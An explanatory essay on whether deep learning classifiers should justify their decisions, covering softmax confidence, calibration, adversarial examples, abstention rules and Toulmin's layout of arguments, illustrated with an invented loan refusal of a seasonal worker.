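# Should deep learning systems have to justify their decisions?

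## What a learned classifier outputs, and what can be asked about it

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by bird species, or loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters. Programmers once wrote the sorting rules by hand. For a learned classifier, they write a training procedure that fits the program's numerical settings to many past examples labeled with the correct category. Deep learning does this with neural networks that have many layers.

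The outputs of such programs now feed into decisions about people. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) mentions social benefits, credit, medical diagnosis and predictive policing. The person a decision concerns (the decision subject) often wants to know why it went as it did. The research field that has grown up around that request is usually called explainable AI, or XAI, a name that goes back to a 2016 call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department.

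Many people in the field want more than an account of how a system works. Wang and Vasconcelos wrote in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019) that it is "difficult to trust a system unable to justify its decisions". To address this, their method marks regions in a photograph of a bird and names, for each region, two species that the network could not tell apart there. A viewer learns something about the network from this, but it is much less clear whether the viewer has received a justification. That depends on what the network computes and on what "justification" means.

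### From input to probability

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes every sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. If $h$ is the list that enters a layer, the list that leaves it is

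$$h' = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the constants, and $g$ is the fixed function. The function $g$ matters more than it looks. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

The last layer outputs one score for each category, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

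The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three species become 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The program reports the species with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. Softmax always divides 100 per cent among the listed categories, so a bird classifier will assign a species even to a photograph of a chair.

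With two categories only the difference between the scores matters, and softmax reduces to the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A $z$ of zero means 50 per cent.

Confidence is the model's own estimate, and neither formula guarantees that it is a good one. Wang and Vasconcelos call it unreliable, noting that networks misclassify many adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a network) with high confidence. Engineers have to separately measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

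A trained network contains no rule to read off because of how it is trained. The weights start out random. The training procedure runs an example through the network, calculates which small change to each weight would raise the probability given to the right category, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It then repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. Nothing in the procedure requires an intermediate sum to match a human concept. The result is a table of numbers, which is large even for small problems. A network with three inputs, two middle layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,006,001 weights and constants. A single weight deep in the network multiplies a quantity that already combines many earlier combinations of the inputs, so its value means nothing apart from the other weights.

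The table still has structure. Wang and Vasconcelos summarise research that found that early layers of image networks tend to capture edges and textures, while units in deeper layers are more sensitive to objects and scenes, though there is also evidence that small groups of units together represent one concept. Researchers had to establish this by experimenting on finished networks, because they could not look it up as they would a line of code.

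### An invented loan application

The following case is an invention, small enough to check by hand. A bank estimates the chance that an applicant will repay from three facts: income in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments on record, and the number of changes of address. Its model computes the log-odds of repayment as

$$z = -1 + 0.05 \times \text{income} - 1.0 \times \text{missed payments} - 0.5 \times \text{changes of address}$$

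and the logistic function turns $z$ into a probability. The bank refuses every application under 50 per cent.

The applicant is a seasonal worker who moves to where the work is. Her application comes out like this:

| Term | Her value | Contribution to $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.0 |
| Income | 36 | +1.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −1.0 |
| Changes of address | 6 | −3.0 |
| Total | | −3.2 |

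A $z$ of −3.2 gives a repayment probability of 3.9 per cent, so the bank refuses her the loan. She would have repaid it, although the model gave a 96.1 per cent probability that she would not. The bank will never discover the error, because it has no repayment record for a loan it did not make.

This model consists of four numbers. A deep network would take the same three facts and produce the same kind of percentage, but through a calculation with a million numbers that nobody can read. Tajouri and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own credit-scoring example, in which people can inspect a short linear score directly but need a further method to approximate a neural network after the fact. The readable model is useful here because anyone can check a proposed explanation of why the bank refused the seasonal worker against the table.

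Even a complete reading of the table settles little. The applicant can follow every line of the arithmetic and still object that moving six times for work has no bearing on whether she pays her debts, and nothing in the table shows whether she is right.

### Description, explanation, justification

An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be asking any of three questions. She may want to know what the model did with her application, to understand in terms she can follow why it produced that result, or to know why this was an acceptable way to decide about her.

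A faithful description answers the request about what the model did, because it is true to what in the model produced the decision. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* counts only such descriptions as "real" explanations. The table above is a faithful description, and so is a printout of every multiplication in a deep network, though the printout would help nobody. A usable description of a large network has to be shorter. Feature attribution, for instance, gives each input a share of the credit or blame, but the shortened description may no longer be true to the network.

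An explanation is any account that lets someone understand why a decision came out as it did. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm returned a "no". They argue that this may be the reason for the refusal, but it explains no more than "because I said so" explains to a child who wants a second piece of candy. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It need only be approximately true. In their example, a car is red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because someone painted it, and because the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three can be true at once, and which one explains the colour depends on whether the question comes up in a physics class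 or in a chat about a friend's odd purchase.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reached a compatible view from a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly in philosophy and psychology. People who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened rather than something else, and they expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. In the loan case, the answer depends on which alternative the applicant has in mind. If she means "why was I refused rather than approved?", the largest factor against her is her changes of address, which took off three points. She might instead mean "why me and not my colleague, who earns the same?" If the colleague has no missed payments and one change of address, his $z$ is 0.3 and his probability is 57.4 per cent. Of the 3.5 points between them, 2.5 come from the moves and 1.0 from the missed payment. Income explains none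 of the difference because they earn the same.

A true list of causes does not explain a decision to a listener who cannot follow it. Miller calls such a list causal attribution, and he thinks that much of the work in XAI stops there. A convincing explanation that misstates the cause is more worrying. Miller grants that where the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing account could serve better than the true cause, and he notes that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. An account chosen because it reassures the seasonal worker would not help her decide whether to object.

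A justification shows why a decision was right, or reasonable to make, by a standard that applies to it. Miller, following Biran and Cotton's survey *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which does not necessarily try to explain the actual process of deciding. Without mentioning weights or log-odds, the bank might write to the applicant that people who move often have defaulted more in the past, that it holds every applicant to the same formula, and that a loan she cannot repay would harm her too. This may be a poor justification, since the claim about people who move often could be false of seasonal workers. But to challenge it, she would need evidence about borrowers and an argument about fairness, not just knowledge of the computation.

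Other writers distinguish explanation from justification slightly differently, and the differences matter for the loan. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a part of justification: the decision-maker identifies the main factors behind the outcome and adds why the outcome is right and just. Suppose the bank defends the refusal by pointing to the applicant's second outstanding loan, which the formula never used. This counts as a justification under Biran and Cotton's wording. Under the definition in *The Case Against Explainability*, it leaves out a necessary part, the main factors behind the outcome, because the second loan did not affect the result. For Tajouri and colleagues, justifications give reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable. Success then depends on the recipient, and the risk is that a well-written letter can make a bad refusal acceptable to the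 person who reads it. The definition that opens the previous paragraph requires more than acceptance, but it leaves open whether a good justification has to include a faithful description.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) distinguishes global justifications, which defend the use of a system, from local ones, which defend a single outcome. A bank that can show good overall results has a case for using its formula, but it has not yet justified its decision about a seasonal worker for whom the formula was wrong.

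The *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019) quotes Biran and Cotton's prediction that the need to justify the decisions of AI systems would grow. Researchers now disagree about how to respond. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, hold that justifiability matters more than transparency, and that it would be a mistake to pursue transparent AI in order to let people challenge decisions. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people deciding whether to contest an outcome need both a justification and a description of the mechanism.

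### Whom to ask

The loan model outputs one number per application, and the only way to query it further is to submit another application with some of the facts changed. A language model can also return sentences when someone asks why it gave an answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes those sentences as a further output, which the model computes from a text that already includes its first answer, rather than as a trace of its internal activations. The paper counts such an explanation as correct if it is consistent with the structure of the subject matter. That is a fair test of whether the stated reasons are good, but it doesn't test whether they produced the answer.

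*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) stresses that people are in a similar position. Humans have always explained and justified what they do without knowing how their brains are wired, so explanation cannot require knowledge of internal structure. The book also tentatively suggests that such knowledge is irrelevant. The comparison supports the first claim well but this stronger one poorly, because people are also good at constructing reasons after the event. Besold and Uckelman point out that we generally do not accept such reasons as adequate explanations. We need evidence besides the statement itself to find out whether a stated reason made a difference to the decision.

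The developer can inspect the weights and run tests, and so is the natural source of a faithful description. The developer can also answer for choices made before training. Kolářová and Schmude, following a classification by Barocas and colleagues, distinguish systems that automate rules already in force, systems that learn to imitate past human decisions, and systems that derive a rule from data to serve a goal someone has chosen. The loan model is of the third kind. Someone chose repayment as the thing to predict and changes of address as one of the inputs, and that person can give reasons for both choices even if the trained model is unreadable.

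Tajouri and colleagues point out that most so-called decision tools only produce recommendations, and that a decision is the step that allocates something. The model's output for the seasonal worker was 3.9 per cent. The bank refused her the loan under its 50 per cent rule, and a bank with a threshold of 3 per cent would have lent her the money on the same output. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that what counts as an adequate answer also depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to build the same Lego castle needs the steps, while someone with another purpose may need the builder's reasons. An engineer at the bank who is looking for a fault needs the table of contributions. The applicant may need to know why the threshold is 50 per cent and why no member of staff looked at her file. She will have to ask the bank, because the model's weights contain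 neither reason.

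## The argument from the confident mistake

The bank's model put the chance that the seasonal worker would default at 96.1 per cent, and she would have repaid. Mistakes like this one are behind a familiar argument for making learned systems justify their decisions. Every way of deciding about people goes wrong sometimes, so the complaint is not simply that the model erred. It is that the error came with a number that looked like a guarantee. Set out in numbered premises, the argument runs:

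1. A high-confidence output works as a claim to have strong grounds.
2. Whoever makes such a claim owes the grounds on demand.
3. A confident mistake shows that the grounds were bad, absent or misleading, and only a statement of the grounds tells us which.
4. So nobody should rely on a system that cannot state its grounds where mistakes are costly.

None of the premises holds as it stands. A narrower conclusion does survive, and it binds the people who use the model.

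### Whether a confidence score is a claim

A radiologist who says she is 99 per cent sure could have said that she was unable to tell, but a softmax layer has to produce a number. Nicolas Papernot, a researcher at Google Brain, wrote in a 2019 article in Communications of the ACM that softmax is a great tool for training but "does not allow the model to refuse to make a prediction". The number is therefore more like a gauge reading than an assertion.

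But people act on gauge readings. When the bank compares the output with its threshold and sends the refusal, it treats 96.1 per cent as strong grounds for refusing, so the claim that the grounds are strong is the bank's. Whether the bank is entitled to make that claim depends first on calibration.

In a well-calibrated model, about 90 per cent of the outputs with 90 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts a model's outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

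$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a bird classifier labels 100 photographs. It assigns 95 per cent confidence to 60 of them and labels 54 correctly (90 per cent), a gap of 5 points. It assigns 70 per cent confidence to the other 40 and labels 24 correctly (60 per cent), a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

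Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this a standard worry in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than small networks from the 1990s but worse calibrated, because their confidence was well above their accuracy. They also found a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant using examples held out of training. With a constant of 2, the three scores used earlier (4, 1 and 0) give a top probability of 73.6 per cent instead of 93.6. The scores keep their order, so the predicted labels don't change.

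Language models have had a related problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before the last stages of training, but matched it less well afterwards.

A constant that suits ordinary photographs may not suit blurred or foggy ones, and researchers still treat this as an open problem. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines whether it helps to also measure how stable the output stays when someone slightly rotates, blurs or brightens the picture. Its tests include 19 kinds of image corruption at five severities on 14 models, as well as deliberate attacks, because confidence is likely to be less reliable under these conditions.

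Good calibration would not eliminate confident mistakes either. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 outputs with 99 per cent confidence, about 100 will be wrong. One confident mistake therefore does not show that the model's confidence was too high.

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide errors about a particular group. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive the seasonal worker's score. Of these, 39 are seasonal workers who would all repay, and the other 961 would default. The model is then perfectly calibrated at that score but wrong about every seasonal worker. The bank could not discover this from its own records, because it lends to nobody at that score.

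So the first premise should be about the person who relies on the score. The score becomes a claim when someone relies on it, and that person needs evidence that it is reliable.

### What a wrong decision can still have in its favour

The second premise, that anyone who claims strong grounds must give them when asked, is stricter than ordinary practice. A witness who recognises her neighbour usually cannot say which features of the face she went by. We believe her anyway, since people are good at recognising neighbours, and we press her only when there is some reason for doubt or when a lot depends on the answer. The refused applicant has reason for doubt, because she knows things about her own finances that the formula leaves out, and a lot depends on the answer, because she is the one harmed if the decision is wrong. It is therefore reasonable for her to ask the bank for its grounds, even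 if people have no general duty to give grounds for every confident statement.

The third premise, that a confident mistake shows something wrong with the grounds, is false of some mistakes. A plastic decoy duck can be painted well enough to deceive an ornithologist. A classifier that labels a photograph of it "mallard" is wrong, but everything visible in the picture supports the label. People can likewise hold false beliefs on good evidence. Most philosophers accept that such beliefs can be justified, since any evidence short of proof can mislead.

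We excuse an error when the grounds for it fell short but the case was so hard that we do not hold the error against whoever made it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a test where difficulty is measurable. Each picture shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program that draws the curves can also compute the right answer and estimate how far each picture lies from the boundary between the two answers. A network trained on about 66 million pictures got 98.75 per cent right. Of its errors, 53 per cent were on pictures within the smallest measured distance of that boundary, compared with 6 per cent of pictures in general. In many of these errors, the crossing is hard for a person to spot too. Such a picture excuses a wrong label but not 99 per cent confidence in it, because confidence on a borderline picture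 should be near 50 per cent.

When a network labels coloured static "robin", the image contains no bird, and no difficulty in the image explains why there seemed to be one. The mistake is like a human belief held without grounds, and the argument depends on mistakes of this kind.

The loan case suggests that a statement of the grounds is not the only way to tell these mistakes apart. The table of contributions lists the model's grounds completely, but it does not settle how bad the refusal was. If people with her record mostly default and the bank had no means of learning about her work, the refusal came from a false belief based on good evidence. If the form asked for her occupation and the bank's files showed that seasonal workers repay, the bank ignored evidence it held. Which of these happened depends on facts about borrowers and the bank's files that are not in the table. With image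 networks, researchers have learned most of what they know about bad grounds by altering pictures and watching the output, without needing any network to state its grounds.

### Ostriches, gibbons and static

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network classified correctly. For each one, they chose a wrong label and used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. They found a barely visible change that worked for every sample on every network they studied. They displayed randomly chosen pictures, all of which AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich" after the change. Later accounts single out one of these, a picture of a yellow school bus. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from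 0 to 1.

Random noise did much less damage. The network still identified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable. Targeted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent. Many of the altered pictures also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the errors were not due to one network's particular weights.

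Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported the best-known confidence figures in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. When they shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The same method also worked on handwritten digits, where a larger shift that still left the digits legible made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

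Their explanation needs only the weighted sum from the first section, with $n$ pixels as the inputs. Someone may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to raise the log-odds $z$ as much as possible. The best plan is to add $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every pixel then pushes in the same direction:

$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

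where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the log-odds rise by 5. A picture that stood at 50 per cent moves to 99.3 per cent (the match with the gibbon is a coincidence). No single pixel contributes more than a trifle, on average 0.0005.

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which comes to 0.05 if all the weights have the same size, and the picture moves from 50 to about 51 per cent. This is why noise is nearly harmless, unlike an aimed change. The loan formula has only three inputs, so small shifts can't add up to much. Shifting each of her three facts by 0.05 in her favour takes her only from 3.9 to 4.2 per cent, so her refusal needs a different explanation from the gibbon mistake.

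Deep networks are more than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them under small changes to the input for tiny effects to add up in the same way. If they are right, a complete and true statement of the grounds for "gibbon" would list many thousands of tiny contributions, none of which would be a reason for anything.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images without starting from a real photograph. The algorithm mutates an image at random and keeps the new version if the network gives it a higher score for some category than any image so far. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced meaningless patterns that a digit-reading network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

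A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 categories reached 99 per cent or more. Regular patterns were far more effective, with a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds. They often contained something typical of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", or the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea for "starfish". Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, so the network was responding to the parts and to how often they occurred. A photograph of a baseball does not contain ten rows of stitching, and a network that represented the shape of the whole ball should have been less confident when the stitching was repeated.

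A sceptic can reply that all of these images come from a search for failures, and that nobody searches for failures in ordinary use. This objection is harder to make against *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which altered images only by masking parts of them. The paper defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that contain no meaningful feature of that category. Its procedure masks an image pixel by pixel, always removing the pixel whose loss least reduces the network's confidence.

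One network correctly classified 92.52 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. When only a selected 5 per cent of each picture's pixels were kept, people could make out nothing relevant, but the network was still right on 92.48 per cent of the pictures. With a random 5 per cent of the pixels, it was right 9.98 per cent of the time, which is about chance. On average, the networks tested were slightly *more* confident about the selected pixels than about the whole pictures.

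This is partly a result of the method, which selects the pixels that preserve the network's own output. Carter and colleagues therefore also trained new networks on only the remnants, and these lost little accuracy on the remnants of test pictures. That is better evidence that the remaining pixels carry real information about the category, though the first network's choice of pixels may have encoded some of its classifications. The remnants chosen for one network mostly failed with others. One network classified 94.8 per cent of its own remnants correctly, while three other networks classified between 25 and 30 per cent of the same remnants correctly. Apparently, many different selections of pixels from a picture can be enough for a network to classify it.

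This matters for justification because the outputs were mostly correct. A network can correctly identify a picture of a ship, with 99 per cent confidence, from a few specks in which nobody can see a ship. Poor grounds are easier to notice when the network makes a confident mistake, but its correct answers may rest on them too.

### Whether the misleading evidence is evidence

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the gibbon pattern is real evidence that people cannot see, although the cases so far suggest that it is rubbish to which the network happens to respond. In their main experiment, the researchers imperceptibly altered each picture in a training set until a network gave it a different label, then filed it under that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be filed under "cat". To a person, nearly every label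 in the new set was wrong. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures.

The new network did far better than guessing, which it should not have done if the faint patterns were meaningless. With wrong labels assigned at random, it got 63.3 per cent right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent and normal training gave 95.3. In a harsher version, every category received one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled cats. A network that learned from the visible content would then get ordinary pictures systematically wrong, but the new network still got 43.7 per cent right. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it got 87.9 per cent right with random labels and 64.4 per cent with fixed ones, against 96.6 for normal training.

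The natural interpretation is that the faint patterns correlate with the categories in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of the dispute, accepts that the patterns are useful predictors and not just accidents of one training set. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and they cite another researcher's altered images, which exploit no such pattern.

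In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people misleading images and asked which label a machine had given each one. With 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images and a choice between the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time. When the alternative was the network's second choice (such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labelled "bagel"), people still agreed with the machine more often than chance on 71 per cent of the images. Even with images that looked like static, people matched images to labels better than chance. This suggests that the machine's grounds for its labels are less alien to people than they look.

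Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found weaker agreement than Zhou and Firestone's result suggests. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the machine above chance when choosing from all 48 labels, but a participant could count as agreeing after matching the machine on 2 of the 48 images. Average agreement was about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent by chance, and on 21 of the images people did no better than chance.

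Dujmović and colleagues then ran a version with plausible alternatives. For example, the network labelled an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence, and participants had to choose among volcano, missile, lighter and table lamp. Across ten such images, agreement with the network fell to 28.5 per cent, where chance would give 25 per cent. People had been making sensible guesses from colour and shape, and those cues fit many categories equally well.

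The two lines of research are more compatible than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern different images. Ilyas and colleagues studied photographs altered with patterns that nobody can see. Zhou and Firestone got their best results with images that have visible parts. On altered digits, where the change was visible, average agreement in the reanalysis was 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance.

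Given Ilyas and colleagues' finding, one could defend the model by saying that the pattern in the picture really is associated with gibbons. Someone taken in by a forged document could similarly say that such documents are usually genuine and that somebody planted this one. But the panda is still in plain view. A person who trusts a forged letter about her neighbour's death while the neighbour stands in front of her has ignored most of her evidence. The defence also cannot be given to the applicant or the patient in a form they could examine. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on such features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

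Zhou and Firestone's finding provides a defence that people can follow, such as "it has red stitching, like a baseball". That supports the modest claim that the image is more like a baseball than a bagel, but comes nowhere near supporting 99 per cent confidence.

Later work has weakened the forgery defence further. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) report that there is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples, and propose one. They suggest that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can then produce a strong false signal for the target by slightly activating many unrelated features. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks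 reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not vary the overlap itself. If they are right, part of the signal for "gibbon" in the altered panda comes from features unrelated to gibbons. The combined effect of those features is not evidence for the label, even though each may be a good predictor in its own right.

Altered images can mislead people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds each and found that the alterations swayed their answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle alterations influence human perception. The first experiment depended on haste. Elsayed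 and colleagues kept the alterations small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see a cat as a cat. People can therefore correct the error by looking again, but the networks in these experiments do not re-examine the image.

### Relying on a system that can abstain

The argument's conclusion was that, where mistakes would be serious, nobody should rely on a system that cannot state its grounds. This does not follow, even from the repaired premises. A system might state its grounds perfectly and still decide badly, as the loan formula does for seasonal workers, while one that states nothing might be right more often than any alternative. Whether such reliability can itself justify a decision is a separate question. People who rely on a system need some way of knowing when it will fail. Firestone made this point to VentureBeat about radiologists who use image classifiers to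 screen for cancer, saying that they will have to know when they are in a situation that the machine does not handle properly.

One way to get this without any statement of grounds is abstention. The system gives no answer when it is unsure, and a person takes over. The rule is easy to derive. Let a wrong answer cost $C$ and a referral to a person cost $R$. At a calibrated confidence of $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, so the system should answer only if

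$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

If a mistake costs 100 and a referral costs 5, the cut-off is 95 per cent.

Under this rule, the system would abstain on the original panda photograph, which the network classified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence, and answer on the altered one, which it misclassified with 99.3 per cent confidence. It would also let through the refusal of the seasonal worker, at 96.1 per cent. A rule based only on confidence filters out low-confidence mistakes, which is very useful where most errors are of that kind, but it does not answer this argument because it lets confident mistakes through.

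Training may also discourage language models from abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, so a model scores best by guessing. They recommend tests that penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions.

A better rule needs a signal other than the final probability. Papernot and Patrick McDaniel developed one, as the article in Communications of the ACM describes. Their method compares the network's internal numbers for a new picture with those for the training examples at every layer. Altered pictures tend to resemble examples from several categories at once until the last layers raise the probability of one wrong answer. When the matches are mixed in this way, the method gives the answer a low credibility score and the system abstains. The method also gives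 low scores to some correct answers, and Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner have since developed attacks on it.

Carter and colleagues noticed another possible signal of whether a confident output is correct, the number of pixels that suffice to produce it. Their networks' errors often depended on especially small sets. The stability test from 2026 offers a third signal. Its designers also tried it against an attacker who knows about the test and searches for pictures whose wrong label survives rotation and blurring. This check matters because attackers can adapt to a defence. The same article in Communications of the ACM describes a defence that rebuilt each picture without its fine noise, which worked until another team altered pictures on a larger scale.

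In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, training a system on images of digits altered to fool it cut its error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent. Such training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images.

How much these failures matter depends on what the system is used for. Someone may put stickers on a road sign to fool the system that reads it, but a bank's model with three inputs is not exposed to invisible noise. In Kindermans and Staats's experiment, the network's ordinary errors were mostly on hard cases, whereas an attack on the pixels cut its accuracy from 98.75 to 12.86 per cent. The lower figure is not an estimate of how the network performs when nobody is attacking it.

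The best case for demanding justification comes from an example without any attacker. Carter and colleagues recall a skin cancer classifier that scored well on test images by relying on rulers, which appear in photographs when a dermatologist already suspects cancer. Because the test images also contained rulers, neither accuracy nor calibration on those images could reveal the problem. Someone had to find out what the classifier was responding to. An investigator with access can do this by covering the ruler and running the picture again, so the system did not have to state it. Anyone who relies on a model where mistakes could do serious harm should therefore be able to show how reliable its confidence is on cases like those at hand, and to say what it responds to and what happens to a case unlike the ones it learned from.

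The seasonal worker is such a case if the bank's records come only from loans it granted under the present formula. An applicant with six changes of address and no missed payments needs an income of at least 80,000 euros to reach 50 per cent, so the records will contain hardly anyone who moved six times on an ordinary wage. If the bank checked for similar past borrowers, it would find too few and send her file to a member of staff, but if it checked confidence, it would find 96.1 per cent and send the refusal.

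## What a justification would have to contain

Suppose a member of staff does review the seasonal worker's file, upholds the refusal and has to defend it in a letter to her. The table of contributions shows the staff member exactly how the score came about, but a defence needs more than that. A theory of argument from the 1950s is still a good guide to what else it needs.

### Toulmin's layout

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that the usual division of an argument into premises and a conclusion hides most of what people do when they defend a claim. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided arguments into six parts instead. His example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. The data are the facts that support the claim (Harry was born in Bermuda). The warrant is the rule that permits the step from the data to the claim (people born in Bermuda are generally British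 subjects), and the backing is whatever makes the warrant trustworthy (the nationality statutes). A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the claim follows. The rebuttal is the set of conditions under which the claim would not follow, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) compares this layout with what organisations should record when they settle a disputed matter. Brandes tests whether a record needs an item by imagining the record without it and checking whether a reader could still explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it, and challenge it. The same test works for a letter to a refused applicant.

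The loan decision needs Toulmin's layout twice, because the bank has to defend both the claim that the applicant would probably default and the claim that it should therefore refuse her. The bank uses the formula to get from her record to a 96.1 per cent chance of default, and a lending policy to get from that number to the refusal.

Philosophers draw the same distinction between epistemic and moral justification. The first concerns whether there are good grounds to believe an output, and the second whether it is right to act on it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) connect moral justification with fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people subject to the decision. They suggest that moral justification requires epistemic justification, because an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair.

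A complete letter would therefore contain the standard the bank applied, the facts of the case, the link from those facts to the outcome, the grounds for trusting that link, the considerations against that outcome, and the bank's authority to decide by that standard. The middle four correspond to Toulmin's data, warrant, backing and rebuttal. The letter also needs the standard and the authority because the bank is defending an action as well as a belief.

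### The refusal, part by part

Without the standard, the applicant cannot tell whether any fact about her counts for or against a loan. The bank's rule is to refuse every application under 50 per cent, but a threshold needs a purpose behind it. If the bank only wants profit, earns $G$ on a repaid loan and loses $L$ on a default, lending pays when $pG$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the chance of repayment. That is the same as

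$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Requiring a 50 per cent chance of repayment is right only if a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns. A bank that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default should require 85.7 per cent. A lender that wants to widen access to credit might accept much less than 50. The bank has to state its purpose before anyone can argue about whether the refusal served it.

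The standard also includes a decision about what to measure. Huang and Grote point out that developers often cannot measure what they care about and have to predict a substitute, which may diverge from it. Their examples include health costs, a poor substitute for health needs. The bank cares about whether people pay their debts, but if its records count anyone ninety days late as a defaulter, seasonal workers who fall behind every winter and pay in full every summer will look like worse borrowers than they are.

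The facts are her income, her missed payment and her six changes of address. She needs to see them because she is best placed to notice an error. If the missed payment turned out to be a clerical mistake, her $z$ would rise to −2.2 and her probability of repayment to 10.0 per cent. The bank would still refuse her, but it would have to remove the missed payment from its justification.

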